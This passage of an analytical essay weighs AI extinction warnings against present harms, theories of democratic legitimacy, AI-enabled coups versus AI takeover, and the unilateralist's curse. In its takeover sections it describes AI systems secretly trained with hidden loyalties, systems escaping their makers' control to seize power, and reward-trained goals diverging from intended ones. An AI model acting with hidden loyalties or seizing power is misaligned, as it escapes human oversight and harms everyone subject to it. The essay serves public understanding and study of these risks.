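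Unlike theirs, O'Sullivan's argument about who benefits cannot settle whether the warnings are true. A locksmith who profits from warning about burglars may still be right about them. The argument also doesn't easily explain why, as Alexander pointed out, so many academics outside the companies share the worry. And there is some tension between O'Sullivan's claim that extinction talk helps companies avoid regulation and his complaint that it has steered regulation towards the largest models. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, put its strongest obligations on those models and required their makers to share technical information with the government. A company that wanted to avoid regulation is unlikely to have chosen that result, unless it expected smaller rivals to suffer more.

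### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

The doubters' most testable claim is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is doing now. In 2023 an editorial in the journal Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". O'Sullivan thinks the debate has abandoned people such as Amazon's warehouse workers, whose handheld devices calculate their routes and monitor their bathroom breaks. He also points to the hundreds of thousands of content moderators, mostly in the Global South, who watch recordings of child abuse and sexual violence so that AI systems can learn to filter them. He says every moment spent on the alignment of an AGI that doesn't exist is taken away from these people.

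Swoboda and colleagues break the claim into steps. Its defenders say that extinction talk has effects, such as more hype and investment or more prominence for technology executives, that draw attention away from present harms. For each effect, one has to ask whether it occurred, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it took attention from anything else. For investment, they find it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT brought money into AI, and that the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. But they grant that executives who resist regulation and propose to regulate themselves could distract from current harms.

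Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts ordinary people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, except for a control group that read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened.

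Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The table shows how the headlines affected that rating and three ratings of immediate harms. The third experiment was a check on the first two.

| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
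| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce three or four apparent effects. The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction judged that immediate harms would matter less. Its corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the threshold, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The third experiment's reported figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

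In the third experiment, participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing the immediate harms. They thought both kinds would matter about equally if they happened. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, treats the experiments as conclusive and says the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful, and in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* she says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present ones.

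Her wording is better, because the experiments measured individuals' opinions shortly after they read five headlines. A person can give high ratings to both bias and extinction, but a legislative committee with time for only one bill or a foundation with one grant left has to choose. The first two experiments also asked about a petition and support for AI policies, which are closer to politics, but the published analysis concentrates on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar reservation, listing agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI leave out well-documented social and environmental harms.

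Governments' actions are mixed evidence on whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms. The UK built a taskforce, now part of its AI Security Institute, whose mandate centres on extreme risks, and O'Sullivan sees this as a sign of misplaced priorities. But he acknowledges that the American executive order also dealt with civil rights, labour and discrimination, and that the EU's AI Act attempts to regulate present harms. A House of Lords committee judged the apocalyptic warnings exaggerated and told policymakers not to let them distract from nearer dangers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. We can't tell from these cases what the same governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

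The evidence about money has the same problem. O'Sullivan reports that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible by careful calculation, have put significant sums into AI safety research. Warehouse workers lost out only if the donors would otherwise have spent that money on them, and donors who care mainly about the far future might have given it to work on pandemics. The trade-off is more direct for researchers and officials, because a limited number of people understand these systems, and a specialist who spends the year on superintelligence is unavailable to audit welfare software.

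It is also unclear how much public attention extinction ever captured. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that campaigns built on existential risk have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) treated extinction as a subject most people had dropped by March 2026, though it returned that autumn. Warnings of extinction may still impress ministers even if they bore the public. Comparing parliamentary agendas before and during the lull would be a better test than another survey of whether these warnings crowd present harms out of parliaments. If they do, those harms should have received more attention during the lull.

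So the claim about distraction is wrong for individual opinion, at least as a large and immediate effect, and remains unproven for institutions. Even if it is wrong for both, this would not weaken the rest of the complaint against the companies. For example, a worker's grievance against the software that times her breaks is equally valid whether or not anyone was distracted from it.

### The objectors

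Some people accept that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and this makes them angrier about who decides. Tristan Harris, a long-standing critic of social media companies, says in a podcast quoted in a February 2026 Daily Maverick column that "six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". According to Harris, leaders of the top laboratories privately expect an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance that everyone dies, and are willing to take the bet. These figures are his account of what others believe, and estimates from inside the industry vary, but his complaint depends only on the leaders thinking the risk is substantial and going ahead anyway.

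Garrison Lovely had raised a related worry two years earlier, in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by reward, has said that "we should not resist succession" by machines. If some of the people building superintelligence regard replacement by machines as the next step in evolution, it matters a great deal who builds it, even to someone who cares only about the outcome.

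Like Lovely, Lazar and Pascal want the public to decide whether anyone should build AGI at all before deciding which guardrails would make it less harmful. They answer the claim that AGI is inevitable by pointing to human cloning, which societies decided not to pursue. The comparison makes their case look a little stronger than it is. Cloning people promised little profit and no military advantage, so governments gave up much less by forbidding it than they would by forbidding AGI. But the example does show that societies can leave a feasible technology undeveloped.

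Lazar and Pascal argue that even if the public voted for AGI, companies asking for its views would not give it control, because a company that invites comments has already decided what people may comment on. Once investors have put in tens of billions, the investors' interests will set the agenda whatever the company's legal form, and Lazar and Pascal think OpenAI's boardroom crisis showed this. They therefore want close democratic oversight and a publicly funded AI developer alongside the private ones.

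They call it "self-evidently undemocratic" for companies to pursue AGI on their own authority. A defender of the companies can object that democracies rarely vote on inventions. Firms may develop whatever the law doesn't forbid, and a legislature that could stop them but doesn't has arguably made its decision. The Daily Maverick columnist who wants AI put to a vote admits that he has no idea what question would be on the ballot. To answer the defender, the objectors have to explain why a legislature's inaction doesn't count as permission, and why a capable few shouldn't decide for everyone even if they would decide well.

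### What gives a procedure its authority?

In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003), Richard Arneson argues that democracy is legitimate only if it produces better results over time than any available alternative, especially in protecting people's rights. On his view, nobody has a basic right to power over other people, and that includes voters, because each vote is a small share of such power. This does not support dictatorship, since dictators have a terrible record. But if some other arrangement did produce better results, people would have no grounds for insisting on their votes.

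Thomas Christiano disagrees in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). People differ about what justice requires, and their judgements lean towards their own interests and experience. If one group is entitled to have its judgement prevail, everyone else has reason to think their interests count for less. Justice therefore requires treating people as equals in a way they can see for themselves, and when people disagree this much, a society does that by giving everyone an equal say. People who overrule a fair vote because they are sure they know better treat the others as inferiors, even if they do know better. The argument also limits what a majority may do, because a majority that strips a minority of the vote or of basic liberties destroys the equality that gave its decisions authority.

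David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that a legitimate procedure must be fair and also have some tendency to find the right answer. If fairness were all that mattered, a society could settle its disputes by tossing a coin, which gives each side an equal chance. But greater knowledge doesn't by itself give anyone the right to command, because reasonable people can dispute who the experts are. A vigilante who happens to catch the real culprit has no right to punish him, while a jury's verdict binds people even when it is mistaken, because a trial is a fairly reliable procedure that everyone has reason to accept.

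Suppose an AI company has a much better record than any parliament of predicting the dangers of AI, and claims that this gives it the right to decide when to build superintelligence. Arneson would ask whether the record is real and whether any feasible arrangement would do better, and could conclude that the company should decide. Estlund would ask why people who reasonably distrust the company should accept its authority. Christiano would say that even an undisputed record does not entitle the company to decide for people who have no say.

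Choosing between these theories may become more urgent as AI improves. In a contribution summarised in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Hofweber argues that voting, debate and legitimacy become harder to defend once AI can predict what people want and shape what they hear. This argument seems most damaging to the view that elections are justified because they reveal what people want. It weakens Christiano's defence less, because correctly predicting someone's vote does not give that person a say.

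In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit asks readers to consider a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. If freedom is the absence of interference, as is commonly thought, the slave is free. Pettit thinks this is plainly wrong, since the slave lives at the master's mercy and would have to worry about his moods. He argues that freedom is *non-domination*, which means that nobody has unchecked power over you, not even someone who would use it kindly. Laws, courts and elections make people free in this sense when they force the powerful to respect the interests of those below them.

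The idea explains why good intentions at an AI company don't satisfy the objectors. Lazar (2024) observes in *Automatic Authorities* that the big online platforms seemed to want to guide people to reliable health information during the COVID-19 pandemic. Twitter's sale in 2022 then showed how easily intentions can change with the owner. Someone who judges by expected results would ask how likely such a change was. For Pettit, the users were already unfree before the sale, because only the owners' goodwill protected them.

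Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, agrees with Pettit only in part. He thinks that removing every possibility of domination is impossible and not even desirable. A state strong enough to restrain every AI company, for instance, could itself dominate its citizens. He also suspects that Pettit's ideal combines several different concerns, which he prefers to state separately: power over others exposes them to a risk of wrongful interference, creates a hierarchy between people who should be equals, and takes away a society's ability to shape its own life.

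### Lazar on AI and power

Lazar defines power over someone as the ability to change that person's prospects, options or beliefs when they can't do the same in return. This power matters more when its effects are larger, when they reach more of a person's life, and when one holder has it over more people. AI can increase all three. One of his examples is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. People could once influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions at the same time only through legislatures and courts. Now the chief executive of the company that makes COMPAS can do it by telling the engineers which definition of fairness to adopt.

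Lazar argues that anyone who holds such power must meet separate standards for what they use it for, how they use it and who they are. The "what" standard requires good ends. The "how" standard requires limits, consistent rules, and ways for people to challenge decisions and remove those who make them. The "who" standard requires that the right people hold the power, which for governing means people whom the governed have authorised. He complains that efforts to make AI "aligned" or "safe" usually address only the "what" standard.

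Lazar's clearest example comes from the pandemic. Health authorities wanted phone apps to record who had been near an infected person. To work properly on nearly every phone, the apps had to use a system that Apple and Google designed. The companies protected privacy by keeping the records off any central database, so human contact tracers could not use them. The companies may have struck the right balance between privacy and public health, but Lazar argues that the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic states either way.

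Lazar also argues that a legislature's silence doesn't count as permission, because authorisation resembles consent, which is doubtful when a person doesn't know what they are consenting to. He imagines a town that lets a computer choose a hundred residents as litter constables, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up rubbish. The stranger really is a constable, but neither of you can show it, so the town has failed to give its constables any authority. Lazar concludes that people must be able to tell who holds power over them, on what terms, and whether the holder is keeping to those terms.

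Advanced AI makes this difficult because companies keep many details secret and even their own engineers can't fully explain why a large model behaves as it does. If Lazar is right, a parliament that has never learned what a company is building cannot authorise it by saying nothing. The argument is weaker where the facts are public. By late 2026 the leading companies had announced their aims and some of their failures. Legislators who still do nothing may have failed their voters, but they can't plead ignorance.

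### If the risk were zero

The contact-tracing case suggests that deciding without legitimate authority can be wrong even when there is no risk of extinction. Nobody thought the apps could end humanity, and the companies may even have chosen well, but many people still find the complaint about who chose convincing. If extinction were impossible, Harris would have to drop the 20% chance of death from his protest, but six people would still be determining the future of eight billion. Lazar and Pascal say that even a perfectly aligned AGI could be unsafe for democracy, because people would be tempted to let it govern them.

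Even if advanced AI posed no risk of extinction, someone might object to private control because the owners could impoverish everyone else, which is still an objection to a bad result. To find an objection to the process alone, we must also suppose that the owners would use their power as well as any legitimate authority would. Arneson would then have no objection, but Christiano, Pettit and Lazar would still object, because on their views people who live under an unauthorised power have a grievance even when it treats them well. The lack of legitimate authority is therefore a separate wrong only if the purely instrumental view of democracy is false. The contact-tracing case is some evidence that it is false, though Arneson could reply that we have learned from long experience to distrust companies and carry that distrust into an example meant to exclude it.

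Someone who holds the outcome view can accept all of this and reply that a separate wrong isn't necessarily the largest one. A surgeon who operates without consent wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds, but a surgeon who has consent and kills the patient through carelessness does something worse. Extinction would also end everything the process view values, including freedom, equality and self-government.

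Lazar allows for this answer. He accepts that a good enough end can override the objections to unauthorised power, although a "moral residue" remains. Preventing the death of everyone is presumably good enough if anything is. But he adds that the end excuses the means only when no less objectionable means would achieve something comparably valuable. A company that claims to be saving humanity would therefore have to show that an accountable body could not have done the job, and it could not show this just by pointing out that nobody has set up such a body yet.

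Lazar does not claim that illegitimate power is a greater danger than extinction. He warns in his slides that "AGI might kill us all", and he tells his audience not to downplay the possibility because it sounds like science fiction. He focuses on what happens if AGI doesn't kill us because he thinks the governance side of preventing extinction is mostly a matter of implementation and political will, and "not so interesting for a philosopher".

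People who hold the process view can still consider unauthorised control the main problem if they think extinction is improbable enough. Companies are already making unauthorised decisions, whereas extinction is only a chance. Someone who puts that chance at one in ten thousand can reasonably worry more about the decisions, but this is hard for someone who accepts Harris's 20%. An objector who shares the industry's fears therefore has to explain why the political wrong is comparable to the death of everyone. The most promising answer is that the wrong might be permanent. Thomas Paine wrote in *Rights of Man* that every generation must be as free to act for itself as the ones before it, and he called the attempt to govern from beyond the grave the most insolent of tyrannies. The rulers he had in mind eventually died, and their successors could repeal their laws. A few people in command of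 a superintelligence might be able to stop later generations from reversing their decisions.

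## Could a few people use AI to seize power, and would that be worse than AI takeover?

Paine's tyrants eventually died, and they needed help to rule. A king who wanted to fire on a crowd needed soldiers willing to shoot, and a president who wants to ignore an election today needs officials willing to keep taking his orders. These soldiers and officials can refuse, stall or warn somebody. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how advanced AI could make such helpers unnecessary. The result would be a *human takeover*, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize decisive and illegitimate power. In an *AI takeover*, AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against human wishes.

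### The people a coup needs

A coup can start with very few people. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to *Extreme power concentration* by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. Such small forces can win because a coup is what game theorists call a coordination game. Each commander has to guess what the others will do, and stays in barracks if resistance looks hopeless or the situation is too confused to judge. But the plotters need everyone else not to resist, and they need people to run the country afterwards. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, probably in part because soldiers and officials there expect one another to refuse to take part.

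AI could remove this check even if every soldier and official stayed loyal to the constitution, because machines would be doing their jobs. Suppose a government automates much of its army and civil service. Someone has to decide whom the AI systems obey when an order breaks the law. If they obey the head of state, a leader who loses an election can order them to keep him in office, and none of them will resign, leak the order or wait for a judge. Until now, even lawful large projects have depended on the consent of many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million, and leaders of organisations that size have to persuade their staff that the work is at least tolerable.

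A company executive might also secretly train an AI system to advance his interests while it appeared to work normally for everyone else. If that system helped build its successors, it could pass on this loyalty, and an army could unknowingly buy software that served the executive. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, though only simple ones that are easy to detect. It is uncertain whether more sophisticated ones would escape detection. Auditors could test a system in a wide range of situations and search its training data, but only if the company gave them access and their own AI tools were good enough.

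A small group might not need systems with hidden loyalties if it alone could use the strongest ones. Companies already use some models internally without releasing them. If one company pulled far ahead, perhaps because its systems had automated AI research, the few people with access could out-plan and out-argue courts, parliaments and rivals that had only weaker systems.

None of this leads straight to ruling the world, because no single government makes all the important decisions today. Seizing power in the United States or China would come closest, especially if that country also led in AI. A few people could also end up in control without a coup. 80,000 Hours imagines a company, Apex AI, whose systems advise a council that directs American AI development. By 2035, models from Apex and one other company draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and filter what its members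 read. The companies' executives could seize control but never need to. Nobody could point to the day when self-government ended, so its loss would be hard to resist.

There are good reasons to doubt that things would get that far. AI research may not speed up enough to give anyone a decisive lead, and competition may keep strong models in many hands. Voters, courts and rival companies would fight to keep the power they have. A would-be dictator might also distrust an AI army because it could turn on him. Armies may be slow to give up human judgement. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a lethal weapon system with no human in the loop by 2030, and fielding one is only one precondition for an automated coup.

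### How 80,000 Hours ranks the two dangers

In June 2025, 80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list of the world's most pressing problems (*Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems*, 2025). By January 2026, the list ranked power-seeking AI systems first, extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third, according to the copy in Small Wars Journal (*80,000 Hours’ List of The Most Pressing World Problems*, 2026).

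The list ranks problems by how much good an additional person could do, which depends on a problem's scale, how many people already work on it and how readily they can make progress. Its order therefore doesn't mean that 80,000 Hours thinks AI takeover would be worse. 80,000 Hours finds it "not immediately obvious" that power in the hands of a few people would be much better or worse than power in the hands of AI systems. Power concentration is especially neglected. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on AI-driven power concentration, and in September 2025 the only public grant round it could find was worth $4 million. Largely because of this neglect, it had suggested in June that power grabs might be even more important to work on than AI takeover.

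It also gave reasons for caution about working on this problem. Solving other problems might largely solve this one, and careless work could make it worse. Publicising how a few people might take over could inspire ambitious people to try, or lead factions to try to seize power first because they expect others to. Giving officials more control over AI companies makes it harder for a chief executive to seize power, but easier for the officials. 80,000 Hours therefore advises most people just to keep the danger in mind.

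Its account of why power concentration would be so bad is less developed than the high ranking might suggest. In *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post introducing the analysis, the writer is most persuaded by the common-sense view that it sounds bad and by a dislike of any universe with a single dominant actor, but admits that this is "very woolly". Many people share the intuition, but it can't help rank the two takeovers, since an AI takeover could also leave a single dominant actor.

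### Who would actually seize power?

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares the two and leans towards thinking human takeover would be worse. He presents the argument as a rough research note and asks for criticism.

He says present AI models are, on average, much more patient, honest and selfless than humans, and he thinks their training explains why. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, whereas AI companies reward their models for being helpful and kind. Companies can also monitor their models far more closely than any society monitors its members. If we had to hand the world to a random person or a random AI system, he would expect the AI to behave better.

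But the people who seize power are not a random sample, so Davidson compares them with the AI systems that would seize power. Both groups are probably worse than average for their kind. An AI system that seizes power has escaped its makers' control, so its training has failed in at least one important way. A person who seizes power is likely to be high in what psychologists call the *dark triad*: narcissism, ruthless manipulation and psychopathy.

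Davidson recognises that the possible variation in AI values counts against his conclusion. We know roughly how human values vary. Most people like friendship, games and love, though some also want dreadful things. We know much less about what future AI systems will want. Even if their values are better on average, the worst systems' values could be much further from ours than the worst people's are, and the worst are the most likely to seize power.

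To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose every person and every AI system has a score for how good its values are. People average 0 and AI systems average 1. Scores in each group follow a bell curve, and any person or AI system below −2 would seize power if it could. The spread is the standard deviation, so about two-thirds of a group scores within that distance of its average. The table shows the average score of those who seize power.

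| | People who seize power | AI systems that seize power |
|---|---|---|
| People vary little (spread 1), AI systems a lot (spread 3) | −2.4 | −3.6 |
| Both vary a lot (spread 3) | −3.8 | −3.6 |
| As in the top row, but an AI system's values have no effect on whether it seizes power | −2.4 | +1.0 |

In the top row, AI systems have better values than people on average, but the ones that take over have worse values. The middle row shows how much this result depends on people being fairly alike. Davidson thinks there may be a long tail of very bad people, and a long enough tail reverses the result.

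The bottom row is an extreme version of Davidson's main answer to the argument from variance. He argues that whether an AI system seizes power depends mostly on whether it accepts human control (*corrigibility*), and only partly on how good its long-term goals are. A system with excellent goals might take over to pursue them, so engineers could fail to make AI accept control but still succeed in making it care about human welfare. His own view is less extreme. He thinks a takeover would be strong evidence that the system lacked corrigibility and moderate evidence that its values were bad.

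He also thinks humans are more likely to be deliberately cruel. They can act from sadism or revenge, whereas an AI system with no interest in people would have no reason to torment them. He expects an AI system that could seize the world to be too intelligent to make huge, stupid mistakes. This point is weaker because he accepts that a human ruler who followed AI advice could do equally well. He also accepts that a ruler who already has everything has less to gain by mistreating others.

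Readers on LessWrong, where Davidson also posted *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, mostly attacked his optimism about AI values. One pointed out that systems trained by reward often learn a different goal from the one their makers intended, and mentioned a program that learned to identify rulers instead of tumours. This example shows that makers don't reliably get the goal they want. But it doesn't undermine Davidson's claim that AI systems will care about things humans can recognise, because a ruler is a familiar object. The critic conceded that these were separate claims, but still expected the goals of more complex systems to become harder to recognise, while knowing of no strong evidence for it.

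Davidson himself raises a more serious problem. Future systems may learn mainly from automated tasks such as programming, where a computer checks the result and nobody rewards kindness. Such training could instil drives to make progress every minute, use resources well and avoid anything unnecessary. A system with those drives that ran the world might fill it with efficient activity of no value to anyone. The agents behind the Hugging Face attack seem to have cared mostly about their scoring, which fits this worry better than it fits Davidson's picture of humble and cooperative machines.

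Davidson gives good reason to doubt that human rulers would have humane values just because they were human. His ranking of the two takeovers is less well supported, because his evidence for good AI values comes from models whose training has mostly worked, while an AI that took over would be one whose training had failed. This difference matters less if the training failed only narrowly. Another LessWrong reader observed that people deciding whether to work on alignment should compare a world where alignment barely succeeds with one where it barely fails, and a system from a near miss would be more likely to keep some human values.

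### Could rule by a few be tolerable?

A human takeover would be less frightening if the winners were likely to rule well, and some people think they would. They argue that dictators have usually been cruel for reasons that superintelligence would remove. Dictators wanted other people's labour or land, as when King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for its rubber. They feared that rivals would kill them. Their subordinates also lied to them. Under Khrushchev, a Soviet party chief promised to triple his region's meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that output suffered for years. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would not need other people's labour or land, would have no reason to fear rivals, and would have an adviser that knew the facts. Making everyone else rich would cost him almost nothing, so he would need only slight goodwill to do it. He would also have centuries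 to correct his mistakes.

People who make this argument accept that it fails if the ruler is a true sadist. They would prefer a small group to a single ruler, since one sadist in a group would be less likely to get his way. Most of them think one ruler would be less dangerous than a world in which millions of people each own an AI system capable of inventing new weapons, but they don't recommend a dictatorship over a free society. 80,000 Hours finds similar arguments plausible but not especially compelling.

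Opponents also cite Leopold, who was good to Belgians under a constitution but monstrous to the Congolese, over whom he had unchecked power. An optimist can answer that greed for rubber explains the difference. But the powerful have also harmed people whose labour they had little use for. The early United States, for example, drove Native Americans off their land. A ruler with all the land he could want would lack that motive, but he might still care little for existing people and prefer AI companions designed to please him. He might also impose a religion or an ideology on everyone out of sincere concern for their good.

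The honest adviser is not guaranteed either, because the ruler chooses what kind of adviser to have. Rulers have often preferred flatterers, and this one could order an AI system to flatter him. Comfort also doesn't reliably make people reflect. A three-year-old who for years gets whatever he asks for, and never meets a difficulty he hasn't requested, might grow up wise, but nobody would risk the future on it. A well-meaning ruler could also make his blind spots permanent. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine the moral errors of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy.

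Every ruler in history could lose power, so neither side can test its predictions about one who couldn't. The hopeful argument is right that past atrocities are an imperfect guide, since many had motives that abundance would remove. It is much less convincing about how long a ruler's goodwill would last if nobody could correct him. It also barely covers the years before his position was secure, when he would have all the usual reasons to be ruthless. Pettit would consider the subjects of even the kindest such ruler unfree.

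### Is permanent tyranny as bad as extinction?

People who think extinction would be worse than tyranny usually argue that survivors might one day get rid of a tyrant. In the discussion under *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader suggested that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he had not needed anyone's cooperation, and that this would hardly differ ethically from extinction. Another replied that the two are extremely different, because a better world remains possible as long as some people are alive.

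How much that possibility matters depends on how firmly the tyranny is established. If it has a 1% chance of collapsing each century, it will probably be gone within 7,000 years, which is short compared with how long humanity might last. But if that chance starts at 1% and halves every century, the tyranny has only about a 2% chance of ever ending. AI makes the second pattern easier to imagine. Strikes and uprisings lose their force when machines do all the work and fighting. 80,000 Hours also points out that a world government would have no foreign enemies, and that AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after his death.

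Human tyranny could be worse than AI takeover if it caused enough suffering. If a ruler tortured everyone forever, extinction would be better. Researchers call outcomes with vast suffering *s-risks*, and Davidson thinks a vengeful human is more likely to cause one than an AI system with alien goals. Real tyrannies have mostly been much milder than that, although the Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Even under the worst governments, most people have kept trying to stay alive, which suggests that they still preferred life there to death.

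The comparison also depends on whether it is bad that future people never exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Unlike many people, he thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only total extinction would deprive humanity of its whole future. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasted another ten million years at a steady population, about 500 trillion more people would live. On Parfit's view, extinction is worse than almost any tyranny whose subjects have lives worth living.

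Other philosophers hold that extinction is bad only because the people who go through it suffer and die too early. On this view, the end of the species would not be bad if it came about because everyone freely decided not to have children. If an AI system killed everyone, that would still be the greatest atrocity in history, with more than eight billion deaths. But permanent tyranny could be worse, because it would harm each new generation. A regime that ruled ten billion people in each of a hundred generations would oppress a trillion people.

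A few philosophers, including David Benatar, think it would be better if no people existed. Benatar doesn't accept killing people to achieve this, so he too would condemn an AI system that wiped out humanity. But he would have even less reason than the others to prefer endless misery to an empty world.

The death of every human might not end everything Parfit wanted to preserve. Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", and a civilisation of AI systems might count. If its members had good lives, someone could believe that much of what matters had survived. Davidson's ranking relies on a similar idea, since he asks how well the winner would use the universe's resources in the long run. By that standard, an AI system that killed everyone and then built something wonderful could rank above a mediocre dictator who killed nobody. People who care mainly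 about those alive today have much less reason to accept his conclusion.

### Probability times badness

One way to combine these judgements is to multiply the probability of each kind of takeover by how bad it would be. In the invented figures below, AI takeover has a badness of 1 and human takeover has a badness of 0.5.

| | AI takeover | Human takeover |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover is likelier | 10% × 1.0 = 0.10 | 5% × 0.5 = 0.025 |
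| Human takeover is likelier | 2% × 1.0 = 0.02 | 10% × 0.5 = 0.05 |

AI takeover has four times the weight of human takeover in the upper row, while human takeover has two and a half times the weight of AI takeover in the lower row. With these badness figures, human takeover is the greater risk whenever it is more than twice as likely as AI takeover.

A single figure for badness can hide a wide range of outcomes. An AI takeover might leave people alive. If extinction scores 1 and an ordinary human takeover scores 0.5, and half of all AI takeovers killed everyone while the rest were as bad as an ordinary human takeover, the average badness of an AI takeover would be 0.75. Human takeovers could vary even more. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the new rulers are merely bad, at 0.3, and a 5% chance that they create something ten times worse than extinction. The average is then about 0.79, and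 nearly two-thirds of it comes from the 5%. Someone who believed those numbers would care more about keeping sadists out of power than about stopping human takeovers in general.

The two probabilities are also connected. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup has to trust AI systems with power and can't easily use other people to control them, so a misaligned system could keep the power for itself. In that case, some attempted human takeovers would end as AI takeovers, and preventing coups might prevent both. The commenter adds that a successful coup would be a sign that alignment was working, because the AI systems would have seized a country and given control of it to the person who asked them to.

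Surveys of researchers and a few early incidents provide some evidence about the probability of AI takeover. But the 2024 survey combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, and some respondents may have been thinking of a dictatorship that ruled through AI, so their answers can't be read as estimates of AI takeover alone.

There is less direct evidence about how likely a human takeover is. Historians can count ordinary coups, but AI systems have never replaced the soldiers in one. In the survey behind MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 AI experts placed power centralisation among the five risks with the most severe expected harms over the next five years, alongside dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, and false information. This shows that specialists take the subject seriously, but it doesn't give the probability of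 a takeover, because power can become much more centralised without anyone seizing a state.

The same experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within those five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% or more. Either the experts thought the risks overlapped heavily, or many of the catastrophes they had in mind were far less permanent than a takeover.

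The evidence on how bad each takeover would be comes from a long record of dictators, who had no superintelligence, and a short record of AI systems, which have never ruled anything. It gives some idea of how the winners might behave, but it doesn't settle how to weigh ten thousand years of subjection against the death of everyone alive. On the figures in the upper row, a person would have to think human takeover more than twice as bad as AI takeover to worry about it more.

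## Does a legitimate process make catastrophe less likely?

Someone who cares only about survival may still want advanced AI under legitimate control, if that makes extinction less likely. The outcome view and the process view would then often lead to the same policies, and it would matter less which danger is worse. The theoretical case that legitimate control makes extinction less likely rests mostly on two simple models, one of honest mistakes and one of competition.

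### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, had a dozen or two rabbits sent from England for hunting, thinking they could do little harm. Many other Australians could have released rabbits and had not, but their restraint made no difference once Austin released his, and the animals' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the story to illustrate a general problem. When any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, whoever judges the step most favourably decides for the whole group, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated its value.

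Suppose five developers each have a dangerous system and a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If any one of them may proceed, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If three of the five must agree, the chance is 0.9%. None of them has to be greedy or reckless to make this mistake. In the general model, each agent wants only the common good, estimates a project's value with some random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a single agent wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time, but at least one of four does so about half the time.

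The figures for the five developers depend on their errors being independent, but developers read the same research and may rely on the same safety tests. The middle row of the table shows the result if there is a 5% chance that all five make the same mistake and the rest of each developer's 10% chance of error is independent.

| Chance that a dangerous system goes ahead | Any one may proceed | Three of five must agree |
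|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 41% | 0.9% |
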